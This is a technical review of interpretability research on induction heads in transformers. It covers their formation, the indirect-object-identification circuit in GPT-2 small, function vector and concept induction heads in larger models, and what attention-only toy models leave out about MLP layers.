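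The third head handled a made-up classification task. Each line of text contained a month or a colour, then an animal or a fruit, then a number from 0 to 3 that depended on the combination. When the model had to predict the number, the head gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines with the same combination. Attention spread evenly over the lines would put about 25% there, and a head that distinguished months from colours but ignored the second word would put about 50% there. Olsson and colleagues list this head in layer 8 in a table but in layer 26 in the text. The difference matters a little because a head in layer 26 can read information processed by many more layers.

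Olsson and colleagues picked out these striking examples and did not measure how much the model's translation or classification worsens without them. They rated this evidence only as making their hypothesis plausible.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" offers two explanations for why the same head would both copy repeated text and match passages that are only similar. The head might run a general algorithm for finding similar passages, of which exact repetition is a special case. Or it might copy literally when it reads token embeddings and behave more abstractly when it reads what earlier layers have computed. In the second case, the induction head in the large model works much like the one in the two-layer model, but earlier layers do the difficult part by representing a French word and its English counterpart similarly. Researchers would then have learned how the lookup works from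 a small attention-only model, but very little about the abstraction.

Olsson and colleagues also expected induction heads in large models to match more than one preceding token. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two-layer transformers can represent induction heads that match any fixed number of tokens, so matching more tokens does not require a deeper circuit.

### Arguing from small models to large ones

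Olsson and colleagues organised their case into six arguments and graded each one. These are their grades for the claim that induction heads account for the majority of in-context learning:

| Argument | Small, attention-only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and in-context learning appear together | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Smeared keys shift both | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
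| Removing the heads reduces in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | None |
| Some induction heads do abstract work | None | None | Plausibility |
| The known mechanism should produce in-context learning | Weak, mechanistic | None | None |
| Large models resemble small ones | None | None | Analogy |

The researchers were more confident that induction heads contribute something to in-context learning. They rated the evidence for this as strong and causal in both kinds of small model and medium in large ones. The fifth argument better supports this weaker claim. An induction head uses precedents in the earlier text, and a longer text contains more of them, so the head should be more useful later on. In a two-layer attention-only model, there is also no obvious alternative explanation for the improvement in in-context learning, since one-layer models have ordinary copying heads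 too and never show it.

A "medium" grade for the majority claim in large models seems generous, given how few snapshots there were and that nobody had removed a head. The grade depends heavily on the sixth argument, which assumes that what holds in small models also holds in large ones. Small and large models go through the same phase change, improve by about the same amount and form induction heads. Olsson and colleagues asked why, if the mechanism were different in large models, their measurements showed no visible sign of it.

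But Olsson and colleagues do report some differences between small and large models in their appendix. In attention-only models, induction heads formed in the last layer, where they write almost directly to the output. In the 24- and 40-layer models, most formed in the first half, so at least a dozen later layers could transform their output. Induction heads were also less sharply divided from other heads in full-scale models. In models with more than 16 layers, a few heads found the right token but lowered its logit. These findings don't contradict the hypothesis, but they do show that the large models resembled the small ones less than the question implied.

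The rival explanation that Olsson and colleagues found most compelling was that a large model might also form other heads during the phase change, which use the output of earlier heads but do something besides induction. Few such heads could fit among the 24 in a two-layer model, but the 40-layer model has 1,600 heads. Above some size, these other heads could together contribute more to in-context learning than the induction heads do. The smeared-key experiment cannot rule this out because it stopped at two layers, and measurements of timing cannot either because both kinds of head would appear together. To settle the question, researchers would have to remove induction heads from large models and compare the effect with that of removing other heads, which they began to do later.

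Outside researchers quickly confirmed the simpler claim that induction heads exist in ordinary models. In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Tom Lieberum, a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, reported that their behavioural test had identified potential induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, mostly starting around the middle layers. In GPT-2 XL, one head in layer 21 attended to the correct next token for almost every word of a repeated paragraph, and a head in layer 12 of GPT-Neo-2.7B did the same. Anthropic had trained neither model, so the heads are not an artefact of its data or architecture. Lieberum did not test how much the models relied on them.

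### Why the change is sudden

Two-layer attention-only models remained useful for studying how induction heads form, because researchers can train them many times and intervene during training. Singh and colleagues intervened with a method they call clamping, fixing part of the computation in its finished form from the start of training to see how the rest learns.

They motivate it with a toy problem in which several quantities are multiplied together. In the simplest version, a model has to learn three numbers a, b and c whose product should be 1, with the loss ½(1 − abc)². The slope of the loss with respect to a has size bc(1 − abc). If all three numbers start at 0.1, this is about 0.01, so a grows very slowly. If b and c are clamped at 1, the slope is 0.9, and a initially grows 90 times as fast. Without clamping, the small values keep one another's slopes small until all three have grown,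 and then the loss falls quickly.

An induction circuit seems to behave similarly. Singh and colleagues identified three interacting parts. The first-layer head copies the previous token, the induction head matches queries with keys, and the induction head then copies the answer to the output. The model learned smoothly when everything except the output copying was clamped, and the abrupt change mostly disappeared when everything except the matching was clamped. More classes of characters slowed the matching and more labels slowed the copying, and either could delay the whole circuit. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) studied an even smaller model, with one head in each of its two attention layers. Of 19 quantities tracked during training, three form the induction head and explain the drop in loss.

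This makes the phase change less mysterious, because a model can improve suddenly without a sudden cause. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) found something similar in a two-layer attention-only model with about 3 million parameters, trained on real text. To divide its training into stages, they tracked the local learning coefficient, λ, which measures how tightly the loss constrains the weights. The volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. For a single weight w with a loss of w², the allowed range is proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the bottom is flatter and λ is 1/4.

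Pauses in the growth or decline of λ marked these stages:

| Training steps | What developed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Bigram statistics |
| 900–6,500 | Common sequences of three or four tokens, and use of position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads, with a jump in in-context learning |

The order resembles the one that Elhage and colleagues found across models with zero, one and two layers. During the second stage, the heads that would later form the induction circuit were already writing to and reading from the same part of the residual stream, before their attention patterns or the model's predictions showed any sign of induction. So part of the circuit was in place thousands of steps before the jump. Hoogland and colleagues found similar stages in other training runs, but they describe the work as a case study and do not claim that other transformers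 develop the same way.

### What decides the timing, and which heads last

Some findings about how induction heads form extend beyond tiny models. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) found that a simple equation using only batch size and context size predicts when the heads form, whatever the size of the model, which supports using small models to study timing. Whether the heads form at all depended strongly on how often pairs of tokens recur in the training data and how reliably the first token predicts the second.

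*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) examined which training texts contribute most to induction heads. These texts were spread evenly over training, not concentrated around the phase change. Induction heads still developed even when 95% of the training samples in that window were masked. The paper proposes that a steady accumulation eventually crosses a threshold, which fits well with the multiplication in Singh and colleagues' toy problem.

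*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) followed three models with about a billion parameters and found that most of their final induction heads appeared within about the first 1% of training, in line with the 2022 results. But many of the heads that formed early did not last. In the model OLMoE, the two heads most selective for induction when the circuit formed had scores of 165 and 156 at that point, but 3 and 1 by the end of training. Of all the heads in the early or final circuit, only about a third were in both.

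Olsson and colleagues had warned that the mechanism behind in-context learning might change even while the in-context learning score stayed constant. This turnover is a mild case, because different heads take over the same operation. It also affects researchers who identify the important heads just after the phase change, since those may not be the important heads in the finished model.

*Universal Response* (2024), a study of induction in large language models, noted that complete weight-level accounts like the one for the two-layer circuit had not scaled to larger models with many layers.

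### Susceptibilities

A more recent line of work tries to find circuits without knowing in advance what they do. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, studied the same 3-million-parameter model as Hoogland and colleagues. They measured how each attention head responds to small changes in the training data, a quantity they call a susceptibility. For a single token in its context, it is

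χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

where Cov is the covariance over many small random changes to the weights. φ is the rise in the model's average loss when only that head's weights change, ℓ is the loss on the token, and L is the average loss. Suppose that the changes to a head that damage the model overall also make "Lund" less likely after "Mira". Then the covariance is positive and χ is negative, which suggests that the head helps predict "Lund". A positive χ suggests that it works against that prediction. (Baker and colleagues first subtract each head's average, so the sign is relative to other tokens.)

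They calculated this for thousands of tokens and every head, then looked for the main patterns in the resulting table. The largest pattern concerned word boundaries and accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. The next set apart the induction heads, the two previous-token heads and a head that attends to the current token. These heads form the induction circuit found earlier through ablations, and it appeared in all four training runs.

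Impressively, the method recovered a known circuit without being set up to look for it. But the pattern accounted for only 1.8% of the variation in the first layer and 0.4% in the second. Baker and colleagues could recognise it because they already knew which heads to expect, so the method would be harder to trust in a model whose circuits nobody had mapped.

*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) used susceptibilities to track the induction circuit as it formed in the same model. *Patterning* (2026) used the method in reverse to choose training data. In a small language model, giving more weight to texts with induction patterns made induction heads form earlier and become stronger, and suppressing those patterns prevented the circuit from forming. These interventions give better evidence than a correlation would that the measurements identify something the circuit depends on.

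Researchers have since applied susceptibilities to ordinary models. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) found responses to hundreds of patterns, including sentence endings, mathematical notation and code syntax, in Pythia-14M, a small model from the openly released Pythia family of language models. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) report in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* that researchers have applied the learning coefficient and related susceptibility methods to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The results are hard to check because, at that size, researchers had no circuit independently identified by intervention to compare them with. Ji and colleagues add that the usual sampling procedure can move each weight by several times its own size, which changes the model's predictions and makes it unclear what researchers can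 conclude about the trained model from the measurement.

They tried to make such a comparison in Pythia-1B, using a circuit that matches closing brackets with opening ones. They first identified the circuit by intervening on it, then measured how tightly the loss constrained each head and MLP layer at 154 points in training. Changes in this measure correlated moderately with changes in a component's causal importance (median correlation 0.51), but much of the correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model. The test did not cover induction heads.

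## Whether the same attention heads do the same work in ordinary language models

Researchers can find induction heads in an ordinary language model by testing it on repeated random tokens. But a head that passes this test may work differently from those in the two-layer models, and the model may hardly depend on it. Barez and colleagues still use induction heads as a recurring case study in their survey of November 2026, but most of the evidence on how ordinary models build and use them dates from 2022 to 2025 and comes from openly released models that are now several generations behind.

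### Choosing between Mary and John

In November 2022, Wang, Variengien and colleagues at Redwood Research published *Interpretability in the Wild*, a detailed account of how attention heads work together in an ordinary model, GPT-2 small. They studied how it finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so they called the task indirect object identification. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average difference was 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John".

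One way to do the task is to list the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads that do roughly this, using a method they called path patching. They ran the model on a normal sentence, but replaced what one head sends along a particular route with what it would send if the sentence contained three unrelated names. If the logit difference fell a lot, the route mattered. They started with the heads that affect the logits directly, then looked for heads that affect those heads, and so on.

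To test the account, they replaced the output of every other head with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. The 26 heads then produced a logit difference of 3.10, or 87% of the full model's. The last column shows what remained when they also removed one class of heads:

| Class | Heads | What they do in the example | Logit difference without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Record at "went" that "John" came before it | 1.31 |
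| Duplicate-token | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and record its position | 0.60 |
| Induction | 4 | Attend from the second "John" to "went" | 0.97 |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Attend from the last word to the second "John", and steer the name movers away from John | 0.24 |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend from the last word to "Mary" and copy it | 2.11 |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to | 4.07 |
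| Backup name mover | 8 | Mostly take over if the name movers are missing | not measured alone |

The "S" in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, John. Removing the name movers from the full model reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because the backup heads compensated. Wang and colleagues guessed that this redundancy comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network.

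### Induction heads with a different job

Two of the four induction heads clearly pass the usual test. On repeated random tokens, they are among the five heads in GPT-2 small that attend most to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, and they raise that token's logit. The other two attend more diffusely, and Wang and colleagues called them fuzzy.

In the two-layer models, an induction head that attended to "went" would predict "went". That prediction doesn't help here, because the model has to produce a name several words later. The S-inhibition heads instead use the induction heads' output as a pointer to the first "John" and as a sign that the name has occurred twice.

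Wang and colleagues tested this by changing the position information and the name information separately. In the original run, they replaced the output of the induction and duplicate-token heads with output from sentences with different position information. This did at least 88% as much damage as altering the S-inhibition heads. When they changed the repeated name but kept its position, the damage was less than 8%. They did not work out how the induction heads encode a position.

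The two-layer models were therefore a good guide to where these heads attend and which earlier heads they need, but a poor guide to what they contribute to this task. From the heads' behavior on random tokens alone, a researcher would have expected them to copy the next word.

The kinds of composition between heads carried over better. In the two-layer models, K-composition accounted for nearly all the interaction between heads, and V-composition contributed little. The circuit in GPT-2 small uses all three kinds: previous-token heads affect the induction heads' keys, induction heads affect the S-inhibition heads' values, and S-inhibition heads affect the name movers' queries. This chain needs at least four layers, so it could not exist in a two-layer model, but it can be described entirely in the 2021 vocabulary.

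### What the 26 heads leave out

This circuit consists only of attention heads, but it does not work without MLP layers. Wang and colleagues left every MLP layer running when they removed heads, and they counted a path between two heads as direct even if it passed through MLPs. The 87% therefore applies to the 26 heads together with all 12 MLP layers.

The researchers also removed MLP layers in a separate test. Removing the first one made the model prefer the wrong name, "John". Removing any other single MLP layer did little harm, but removing the other 11 together lowered the logit difference to −1.1, so the model again preferred "John". The later MLP layers are therefore necessary as a group, but the study did not establish what they contribute.

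The account of the heads is also incomplete. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, then removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should hurt performance equally. This held for random sets of heads and for whole classes of heads. But Wang and colleagues also searched for sets that would break the rule, and found some for which the two results differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the model evidently has other ways of doing the task.

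The test sentences were very uniform. Wang and colleagues generated them from 15 templates, such as "After the lunch, [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE]", and versions with the first two names swapped. They filled these with 100 English first names and 20 common words for places and objects, all one token long. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names occurred twice, reduced the logit difference to 1.23, and GPT-2 small wrongly preferred "John" 23.4% of the time. Adding a sentence about John instead had no such effect.

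The researchers had predicted this failure from the circuit, which is some evidence for their account of it, though they admitted that someone could have found such examples without knowing the circuit. In the altered sentences, the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the original account does not cover. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, the researchers again found a small set of heads that directly affect the answer, but some of them attended to neither name.

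Researchers still use the task as a test bed. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small got 79.7% of the paper's prompts right. That is well below 99.3%, presumably because the prompts differed or because the model had to do more than prefer one name to the other to be counted as right.

### Larger models in the same family

A circuit found in one model from 2019 could be peculiar to that model. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for the same circuit in Pythia models of different sizes. Pythia is useful for this because its developers published 154 snapshots of each model, covering 300 billion tokens of training.

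Tigges and colleagues studied four simple tasks, including indirect object identification, in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They searched each training snapshot for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance. Induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion training tokens. Name-mover heads appeared between 2 and 8 billion, at about the time the models learned to pick the right name.

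Individual heads did not keep their roles during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. Other heads took over, and performance stayed about the same. To test whether the procedure had changed, Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the effect at each step of the procedure passed through the expected kind of head. For example, they compared the effect of removing the S-inhibition heads' influence on the name movers with the effect of removing all earlier heads' influence on them. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, these shares stayed fairly constant through training and were generally above 50%. The share for the heads that write the final answer was above 70%.

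The circuits differed between models in some ways. The one in the 160-million-parameter model had no duplicate-token heads, though those in the larger models did. Heads that suppress repeated names helped the Pythia models, whereas their counterparts in GPT-2 small had worked against the right answer. Larger models also tended to use more components for the same task, with a correlation between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task.

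This is good evidence that the procedure is stable, at least for a task that small models can do. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow more varied solutions, and that all their models share one design and one training set. They compared small and large ordinary models, all of which have MLP layers, so their results support starting with a model like GPT-2 small more directly than they support starting with attention-only models.

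### Finding the next word by its position

The induction heads in GPT-2 small's name circuit get their information the way Elhage and colleagues described. Wang and colleagues found two previous-token heads that affect the induction heads' keys, and no head that significantly affects their queries. *Talking Heads* (2024) also describes the link between one of these previous-token heads and an induction head as key composition.

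Induction heads in GPT-2 can also form through Q-composition, which Olsson and colleagues described as pointer arithmetic. In "Mira Lund ... Mira", a duplicate-token head passes on the position of the first "Mira" (1), and the induction head attends to the next position (2), which holds "Lund".

A head can add one to a position with an ordinary matrix. Suppose a model represents position n as a point on a circle, at an angle of 10n degrees. Rotating any of these points by 10 degrees gives the next position, and W_QK can perform the rotation because rotation is a matrix multiplication. The copied code for position 1 turns into the code for position 2, and its dot product with the code for position k is

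cos(10° × (k − 2))

This is highest at k = 2, as required. The neighbouring positions score 0.985, so a real model would need extra dimensions that change faster with position to single out the right one.

With K-composition, the induction head itself compares the current token with earlier ones, whereas with Q-composition, the duplicate-token head has already made that comparison and the induction head only has to compare positions.

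The two mechanisms can also fail in different ways. Suppose "Mira" occurs at positions 1 and 7, followed once by "Lund" and once by "Berg". A K-composition head splits its attention between positions 2 and 8, which are both reasonable. In the circular scheme, a duplicate-token head that attends equally to both copies of "Mira" would average the codes for 1 and 7. The average points in the direction of position 4, so the induction head would attend to position 5, which is unrelated to "Mira".

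Elhage and colleagues kept positional information out of the residual stream, so their models could not learn this construction. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to every token embedding, so its heads can copy positional information starting in the first layer. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) identifies five heads in GPT-2's second and third layers as positional.

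The model Elhage and colleagues studied left no room for Q-composition induction heads because of how it encoded position, not because it lacked MLP layers. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes both the K-composition and Q-composition versions of induction heads as mechanisms of two-layer attention-only transformers, and rewrites a psychological model of human memory as a Q-composition induction head.

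The 2021 toy models' choice to keep position embeddings out of the residual stream looks better in light of later designs. Pythia and Llama models also keep them out, using rotary position embeddings that act on queries and keys, whereas GPT-2 adds its position embeddings to the residual stream. However, a model can apparently reconstruct positions. Tigges and colleagues found that S-inhibition heads in a Pythia model pass on positional information, even though the embeddings contain none. So a rotary model might still build some induction heads through Q-composition, and the test on random tokens would not distinguish them from heads built through K-composition, because both kinds pass.

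### Removing heads from a 66-billion-parameter model

Olsson and colleagues had not removed any heads from their large models. Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues did this with OPT-66B in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022). OPT-66B, which Meta had released as an open counterpart to GPT-3, has 4,608 attention heads in 64 layers. They used "in-context learning" to mean doing a task from a prompt, and measured accuracy on 14 tasks with zero, one or five examples.

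They estimated each head's importance from how sensitive the loss was to its output, then removed heads in steps of 10%, starting with the least important. Average accuracy barely changed until about 70% of the heads were gone. The model could lose only about 20% of its MLP layers before accuracy fell when the prompt contained no examples, and only about 10% when it did.

Bansal and colleagues also tested every head on repeated random tokens. A small set of heads, mostly in the upper half of the model, attended to the token after the previous copy of the current token. These heads tended to be among the important ones, and Bansal and colleagues took this as support for the idea that induction heads contribute to more sophisticated in-context learning.

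The support is fairly weak, because they never removed the induction heads as a group. An overlap could arise if important heads simply do many things, one of which is induction. Their own results also suggest that the model can spare some of its induction. The total prefix-matching score, added up over the remaining heads, began to fall steeply once they had removed 40% of the heads, but accuracy held up until about 70%. (The two measurements used slightly different rankings of the heads, so the comparison is rough.)

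### Function vector heads

Induction might not be enough for a prompt such as "France → Paris, Spain → Madrid, Japan →". An induction head can copy "Paris" or "Madrid", but "Tokyo" does not appear in the prompt, so the model has to infer that the task is to name capitals.

Some heads seem to carry information about which task a prompt's examples demonstrate. To test a head, researchers can average its output over many prompts for one task and insert the average into a prompt whose examples have shuffled answers. If the model then becomes more likely to answer correctly, the head has supplied information about the task. Researchers call the combined output of such heads a function vector, and the heads function vector heads.

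In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared function vector heads with induction heads in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They took the top 2% of heads by function vector score and the top 2% by induction score. In seven models the two groups had no heads in common, and in the others the overlap was 5–15%. But a typical function vector head still had a higher induction score than about 90–95% of the heads in its model, and a typical induction head ranked similarly high by function vector score.

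Yin and Steinhardt then removed up to 20% of the heads by replacing each head's output with its average, and measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples in each prompt. At first, removing induction heads lowered accuracy more than removing random heads, as earlier studies had found, and removing function vector heads lowered it even more. The researchers suspected that a few heads with both roles were responsible, so they repeated the experiment, sparing the top function vector heads when removing induction heads and vice versa.

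In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads still lowered accuracy considerably, and the gap widened with model size. In the smallest model, removing either kind of head had similar effects, so studying that model alone would have led to a different conclusion.

The comparison somewhat favours function vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt selected them for their effect on answers to prompts with examples, but selected induction heads for where they attend in random text. Scoring and testing the function vector heads on different tasks reduces this bias, but heads chosen for their effect on one set of such tasks are likely to matter for another. Leaving the heads with both roles intact also does not show which role made them important. The negative result for the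 other induction heads is more convincing because it does not depend on how function vector heads work.

### The reply that the 2022 paper measured something else

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues defined in-context learning as the fall in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. Yin and Steinhardt measured this too, and found that in models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected it more than removing function vector heads did. They think their conclusions differ from those of Olsson and colleagues mainly because this measure differs from their other one.

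This is a good defence of what Olsson and colleagues claimed about loss. They were open about their choice of measure and explained how it differed from learning a task from examples. But the induction heads' lead on this measure shrank as models grew, which counts against a claim about large models. In the smallest models, removing either kind of head had no more effect than removing random heads. This is odd, because Olsson and colleagues found their strongest effects in even smaller models. The results can't be compared directly, though, because Olsson and colleagues removed one head at a time and kept all attention patterns fixed.

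The defence does not cover the 2022 paper's broader suggestion that text-copying heads might also underlie translation and learning from examples. Many readers took this suggestion to be the main message, and for prompts with examples, the results from models above a billion parameters are evidence against it.

### Induction as a stage in training

Induction heads may still matter for how models come to learn from examples. In the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appear around step 1,000 of 143,000 (about 2 billion tokens) and function vector heads appear around step 16,000 (34 billion tokens). Many of the function vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, which fell as their function vector scores rose, and no head changed in the other direction.

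Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction is an early version of the more complex mechanism. They also consider that these heads may combine induction with something else, and that their induction scores may fall only because their attention becomes more varied. They note that removing induction heads during training could test the first idea.

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, encouraged induction while training models with 130 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters. They inserted snippets of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens again. At the start of training, a snippet preceded about half of the texts, and this share fell steadily to zero. All models of the same size got the same amount of computation.

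Training on the snippets increased induction activity but did not reliably improve learning from examples. At a billion parameters, the best variant averaged 24.3 on 14 standard benchmarks, compared with 24.2 for a model trained only on natural text. That model did best on 19 simpler tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list.

Sabry and Belz also removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer. This hurt learning from examples more than removing random heads did, and the relative drop was largest in the models trained only on natural text. In the other models, the extra induction seems to have been spread over more heads and partly redundant. The comparison with random heads doesn't show whether the damage came from heads that also act as function vector heads. Either way, how strongly a model's heads respond to repeated random tokens does not reliably show how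 much the model relies on those heads.

### Three circuits in a two-layer network

Small attention models can learn to recognise a task if the training data requires it. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Meta Learning Induces Multi-Phase Circuit Emergence*, trained a network with two attention layers followed by an MLP that chooses the answer. They invented three tasks that each assigned different labels to the same 64 kinds of item. The network saw four items with their labels under one task, then had to label a fifth item that was not among them. It could not do this by copying a label, so it had to work out which task it was doing.

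Accuracy rose in three jumps, and the attention patterns changed each time:

1. At 30–40%, both layers attended only to the item in question. The network had memorised its possible labels and in effect guessed among the three tasks.
2. At about 75%, the first layer attended to the labels in the examples but ignored which item each belonged to.
3. At 100%, the first layer combined each item with its label, and the second layer attended to these pairs.

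It may seem surprising that labels alone are useful. Minegishi and colleagues explain it with a simpler version that has two tasks, in which no two items share a label and no item has the same label under both tasks. Suppose the item in question is either "A" or "B", depending on the task. If "A" appears in the examples, it belongs to another item, so the answer must be "B". With eight items and four examples, the wrong label appears in the examples with probability 4/7. If the network guesses in the remaining cases, its accuracy is

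4/7 + ½ × 3/7 ≈ 79%

This could help explain the odd finding that large models often still do well when the examples in a prompt have random labels.

In the final circuit, the first layer acts much like a previous-token head, bringing each item's information to the label that follows, but the second layer does not perform induction. When Minegishi and colleagues used only one task and always included the item among the examples, the usual induction circuit formed instead, so the induction head was partly a product of the data. A researcher who trains a small attention model on a copying problem will find a copying circuit, even if the same design could learn something closer to what large models do with examples.

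When Minegishi and colleagues gave the network several heads per layer, accuracy improved more smoothly, but the circuits still changed abruptly. A smooth loss curve in a large model is therefore weak evidence that its circuits don't change abruptly. However, the task was artificial, so the result does not establish that ordinary language models go through these three stages.

### Copying tokens and copying words

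Induction in the two-layer models worked on single tokens, but many words consist of several tokens. Llama-2-7b's tokenizer, for example, splits "windowpane" into "window", "p" and "ane". In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) asked whether some heads in Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b copy whole words at once.

To find such heads, they used a sequence of random tokens that ended in a name or phrase of several tokens. They repeated the sequence up to and including the phrase's first token, and recorded each head's output at the position just before that token. Then they inserted this output into a run in which the first copy had been scrambled. If this made the phrase's second token more likely, the head had apparently carried information about more than the next token, and they called it a concept induction head. They identified token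 induction heads similarly, by measuring the effect on the next token in a purely random sequence.

The two rankings had few heads in common near the top, and the top heads in each attended to different tokens. When the next word was "windowpane", token heads attended to its first token, "window", and concept heads to its last, "ane". A few heads attended to both to some degree.

Removing token heads and removing concept heads had different effects in Llama-2-7b. Without the top token heads, the model could no longer copy nonsense, but it could still translate lists of words. Without the top concept heads, it got worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms, but could still copy nonsense. In both cases it could still copy ordinary English words, since it could use the other kind of head. Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b behaved similarly, but the results for removing token heads from Pythia-6.9b were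 less clear.

When Feucht and colleagues removed 32 token heads and asked Llama-2-7b to copy a sentence, the model often paraphrased it. "In many cases have caught myself" became "I have caught myself many times". When asked to copy a Python loop, Llama-3-8b rewrote it as an equivalent one-line expression.

They also tested whether concept heads carry meanings that do not depend on a language. They took the outputs of the top 80 concept heads while Llama-2-7b was translating "child" from Spanish to Italian, and inserted them while it was translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model tended to produce the Chinese word for "child". When they inserted the outputs of function vector heads in a similar experiment, the model still translated the second prompt's word, but into the first prompt's output language. So in translation, concept heads help determine the meaning of the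 output word, and function vector heads help determine its language. The two groups overlap, since in both Llama models the head with the highest concept score also had the highest function vector score.

This makes it harder to judge whether Olsson and colleagues were right. They had allowed for a broad kind of induction that matches words by meaning, and had found a head that attends to the right English word during translation into French. Concept heads fit that description well and matter for tasks that involve meaning. But Olsson and colleagues found their example among heads that also pass the test on random tokens, whereas Feucht and colleagues found that the heads that copy meanings are mostly not the ones that copy exact tokens.

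Some researchers go further and describe function vector heads as performing induction over abstract variables. If all of these count as induction heads, the claim that induction heads drive in-context learning is much easier to defend, but it no longer identifies a particular mechanism. The two-layer circuit explains how a head matches one token with an earlier copy of it, but not how a model represents "child" in a form that it can express in Chinese or Italian, or how it recognises that the task in a prompt is to name capitals.

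## What leaving out the MLP layers hid, 2022 to 2024

The 2021 method can describe what goes into an MLP neuron and what comes out of it, but not what happens in between. In an appendix, Elhage and colleagues worked this out for a one-layer transformer with an MLP layer. Path expansion handles the weighted sum that each neuron takes of the residual stream:

neuron inputs = Id ⊗ W_I W_E + Σ_h A^h ⊗ (W_I W_OV^h W_E)

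W_I is the matrix of weights from the residual stream to the neurons. If W_U replaced it, the equation would give the logits of an attention-only model. The first term is the current token's effect on each neuron, and the other terms are the effects of the tokens that each head attends to. The output side is also simple, because a neuron in a one-layer model raises or lowers each logit in proportion to its activation.

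The expansion can't be carried through an MLP's activation function. Suppose a neuron computes max(0, m + j − 1), where m is 1 if a head has brought in "Michael" and j is 1 if the current token is "Jordan". The output is 1 for "Michael Jordan" and 0 for either name alone, so to explain the neuron, researchers have to recognise that it detects a particular person. In a deeper model they have to interpret neurons at every layer, because neurons feed into other neurons.

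Elhage and colleagues therefore needed neurons that a person could interpret, but they found few. In 2023, Olah named "little traction on understanding MLP layers" as the paper's biggest weakness. One of the exceptions he listed was a single neuron for the word "an", which two other researchers had found.

*Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) extended the comparison with a compiled program, likening a network's activations to the program's variables. A line of code makes sense only to someone who knows what its variables stand for. In an attention-only model, researchers could multiply out the layers until each table had tokens on both sides, so they never had to work out what the values in between meant, as they do in a model with MLP layers. Leaving those layers out had thus removed most of the parameters and also the problem of working out how a model represents things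 internally.

### Facts, conjunctions and clock arithmetic

Other researchers were meanwhile finding out what MLP layers do. Geva and colleagues (2021) treated each neuron as a key paired with a value. If k_i is the vector of a neuron's input weights and v_i the vector of its output weights, the layer computes

MLP(x) = Σ_i act(k_i · x) v_i

where act is the activation function and biases are left out. When x matches the key, the neuron adds its value to the residual stream. An attention head also matches keys and adds values, but it computes them from the text in front of it, whereas a neuron's are fixed in training. This makes MLP layers a natural place to store facts that the text does not contain. Meng and colleagues (2022) used ablations to locate factual knowledge in MLP layers, and then changed what the model "knew" by editing them.

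Attention-only models can also store facts, such as the skip-trigram that completes "Knesset" after "Israel" and the bigram "Barack Obama", but they are bad at combining several clues. If "Michael" and "Jordan" each add 1 to the logit of "basketball", the full name adds 2, but the name of any other Michael also adds 1. The neuron above avoids this problem. More generally, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) argues that a head can mostly relate two input tokens to one output, while an MLP layer is well placed to detect a combination of many tokens. Someone who had studied just attention-only models would have seen factual recall, but would probably have looked for it in the wrong part of a large model.

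Modular addition is a clearer case because researchers worked out the algorithm. Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer, with an MLP layer, that had learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed number, as on a clock. The network used a Fourier strategy, which turns numbers into angles. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites modular addition as a simple task that a network solved in a way nobody had anticipated.

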